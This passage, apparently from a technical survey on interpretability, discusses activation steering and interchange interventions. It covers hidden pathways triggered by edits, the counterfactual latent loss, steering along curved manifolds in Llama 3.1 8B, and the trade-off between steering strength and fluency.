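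| B, case 2, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the intended class, but in case 1 the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero for every real state. The edit made $h_4$ negative, which pushed $u_3$ above zero. If we checked only the class, the experiment would seem to confirm that the vector carries the difference the network uses to tell A from B, even though the network never recognises a real A through $u_3$.

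Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the edit changes the class only by activating a hidden pathway holds only for case 1. In case 2, the score comes from $u_1$, which also identifies one of the real A states, but here the inputs that activate it are abnormal. The edit works partly by accident, because the new values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ add 0.5 to $u_1$, just enough to cancel its threshold. The rest of the input comes from $h_4$, whose value of 0.5 is left over from the original B state.

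They also argue that the flip must be an artefact because it disappears when they move the edited state to the nearest point between the two real A states. In both cases, this point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and its score is zero.

That point is a poor test, however, because it is the midpoint of the two A states. Every point on the line between them has the form $(t,\ 1-t,\ 1,\ 0)$, and its score is

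$$\max(0,\ 0.5t - 0.25) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - t).$$

This is positive everywhere except at $t = 0.5$, so the projection moves both edited states to the only point on the line that the network assigns to B. No real input produces the midpoint either, so the failure to flip there is weak evidence about how the network treats a natural A state. The activation of $u_3$ is better evidence for a hidden pathway in case 1, and a researcher can check for this kind of activation by listing the units that an edit activates and real inputs don't.

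### Effects that appear only in other contexts

An edit can look safe on every prompt a researcher tries and still cause trouble on others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the example with a class C and a context value $v$, which stands for information from elsewhere in the input. The scores are now

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1,$$

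and a tie goes to the class that comes first in the alphabet.

After the edit in case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5, so $y_A = 0.25$, $y_B = 0.25$ and $y_C = v - 0.5$. The network answers A if $v$ is at most 0.75 and C if it is higher. Without the edit, the network can't answer C unless $v$ exceeds 1.25. In tests with $v$ below 0.75, the edit would always appear to turn B into A. But when $v$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network answers C, which it would not do from either the original state or a real A state.

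Nobody can test an edit in every context, but Grant and colleagues recommend repeating it in varied contexts and reporting how far the edited states diverge in directions that affect the output. For example, a developer steering a chatbot could test a refusal vector on long conversations and other languages as well as on the short prompts used to build it.

### Training edits to stay near real states

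Another approach is to look for edits that keep the network's states within their normal range. DAS normally optimizes a direction only so that editing along it produces the right output. Grant and colleagues add the counterfactual latent loss, which also trains the direction so that the edited state resembles those from real inputs with the intended variable values.

Take the network that adds three digits. Copying the sum $S$ from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) should produce a state with $S = 9$ and $x_3 = 3$. Real inputs such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3) have exactly those values, so averaging their states gives a target $h_{CL}$. If $\hat h$ is the edited state, the loss is

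$$\frac12\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

which is lowest when the two vectors match in both length and direction. A weight $\epsilon$ sets how much this counts relative to the usual DAS loss.

The researchers first tried the combined loss on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With small values of $\epsilon$, edited states moved closer to real ones without any loss of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Few examples in the original dataset had the required values, so they had to generate a matching input for each edit.

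They then built an artificial task with ten classes arranged on a grid by two variables, plus 16 coordinates of noise. A version of the loss that covers only the directions for the two variables replaced the usual DAS loss entirely. This reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The two methods would have looked nearly equal on a benchmark that reported only IIA.

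The difference mattered more when the researchers trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, more closely or more widely spaced group. The new loss gave higher IIA on the second group. Across 30 trained alignments, the distance from real states during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on that group ($R^2 = 0.73$). An increase of 0.1 in the distance went with a drop in IIA of about 3.4 percentage points.

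This link is suggestive, but the 30 alignments came from three training methods with different objectives, so another difference between the methods could affect both divergence and transfer. The data were also artificial, and the network that classified them had a single hidden layer. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

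### Steering along a curve

Steering usually moves a state in a straight line, which is a problem if the states the network actually reaches lie on a curve. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, the line from Monday to Thursday would pass the centre at a distance of only 22% of the radius, where no day is much closer than any other.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the state along it. They call this manifold steering. A manifold is a curved surface or line within a larger space, though Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) caution in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture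 Concept Manifolds?* that it is an open problem whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some went to unrelated words. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measuring how far the steered outputs strayed from it.

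| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve of real activations than a straight line was. Because the search aimed only for natural outputs, this is good evidence that the shape of the activations affects what the later layers compute.

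The curve may also explain why steering with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder is often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues found that one feature may cover only a small stretch of a curve. Increasing only that feature pushes the state off the curve instead of along it.

Manifold steering requires labelled examples and a known order, such as the sequence of the months. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to avoid these requirements by training a small network to assign short distances to pairs of activations that lead to similar outputs, and then steering along the shortest path by that measure. They used the same four tasks and the instruction-tuned version of the model. Lower scores again mean more natural outputs, but they are on a different scale from those in the table above and can't be compared with them.

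| Task | Score, straight line | Score, fitted curve | Score, learned path | Final probability of target, line or curve | Final probability of target, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

The fitted curve lost its advantage over the straight line here, probably in part because neither changed the model's outputs much. On the days task, they made the target the model's top answer at the end of the path only 29% of the time, compared with 76% for the learned path. An edit can score well for naturalness by leaving the outputs almost unchanged, and Oozeer and colleagues think this explains why their learned path scored worse on letters and ages. Their method also replaced the model's entire state at that point,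 while the other two replaced only 64 dimensions of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path.

In all four tasks, the answer is itself a value of the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that refusal lies on this kind of curve.

### Why strong steering makes text worse

Other researchers keep the straight line and try to predict how far a user can safely go. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate two effects of steering. Preference is how strongly the model leans towards the target concept, and utility is how likely it is to write a coherent answer to the question at all. They suppose that the later layers read a state less reliably the further it is from the normal range. For positive steering strengths $m$, reliability is

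$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-p},$$

where $m_+$ is the strength at which the line passes closest to real states, and $L$ and $p$ control how fast reliability falls. Preference and utility, both measured in log-odds, are then

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u\,D(m) + b_u.$$

The factor $\alpha$ measures how well the steering vector matches the concept, and the remaining letters are constants. With invented values of $m_+ = 0$, $L = 25$, $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta_u = 4$ and zero for the other constants, the formulas give:

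| Strength $m$ | Reliability | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 hardly changes preference but almost halves utility. Xu and colleagues observed curves of this general shape in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The formulas fitted the curves closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. Scaling up fine-tuned weight changes produced similar curves, so the trade-off is not limited to steering vectors.

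However, a good fit does not establish the explanation, because the formulas have many adjustable constants and the researchers fitted reliability to the outputs instead of calculating it from how far the activations were from real ones.

Strong steering can also do harm through a different mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified language model in which the step after the edit is linear, so there is no hidden pathway to activate. They proved that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most words rises and then falls, until only a few words remain likely.

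For example, suppose "great", "good" and "table" start with scores of 0, 2 and 4, and each unit of steering adds 1, 0.8 and 0 to those scores. The probability of "good" is 12% without steering, 67% at strength 5, 50% at strength 10 and 12% again at strength 20, where "great" has almost all the remaining probability. A chatbot steered this strongly would keep repeating the same word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probabilities of words unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of related words, which leaves a useful range of strengths in between. The best strength varies with the prompt.

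Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that leaving the normal range causes some of the damage. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by removing noise, on a billion real activations. After steering, they added noise to the activation and used the diffusion model to remove it, which moved the activation back towards real ones. The resulting text was more fluent than text from steering alone that expressed the target concept equally strongly. If the only problem had been too much of the concept, this repair would not have helped.

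### Whether an intervention should look natural

We cannot require every intervention to stay near real states, because a do-operation may have to create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. With a perfect barometer, for example, the reading is never low when the pressure is high. Pushing the needle down when the pressure is high creates that combination, which lets us separate the effect of the needle from the effect of the pressure.

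The theorem about patching leads to the same conclusion. If edits had to stay within the normal range, researchers could freely edit only variables whose values already occur in every combination. Yet they most need interventions when two variables always change together, as air pressure and the reading on a perfect barometer do. The counterfactual latent loss has the same limit, because it averages real states that have the intended combination of values, and no such states exist when the edit would separate two concepts that always occur together.

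An edit to a network can be unsafe even if it is small and uses familiar values, whereas a small policy intervention is safer than a large one because people don't notice it. In the four-coordinate network, copying $h_4$ from the second B state into the first A state gives $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, and copying $h_2$ from the second A state into the first gives $(1, 1, 1, 0)$. Both are new combinations of ordinary values. The first leaves $u_3$ inactive, and the network still detects A through $u_1$. The second raises $u_3$ to 1, which activates the hidden pathway.

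Whether a network can reach a state also depends on which inputs one considers. A dataset may have no photograph of a sparrow with webbed feet, but an artist could draw one. If the drawing and the edit activate the same units and lead to the same output, that supports treating the edit as a change to the concept. A matching activation is stronger evidence of this than a changed answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) similarly compares a steering vector with the activation that the model itself produces for the target.

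Some edits put the network in a state that no input produces, such as $(3, 2, 1)$ in the three-unit network. A developer who plans to deploy such an edit still needs to know what the network does in that state, and can find out by running the network with the edit.
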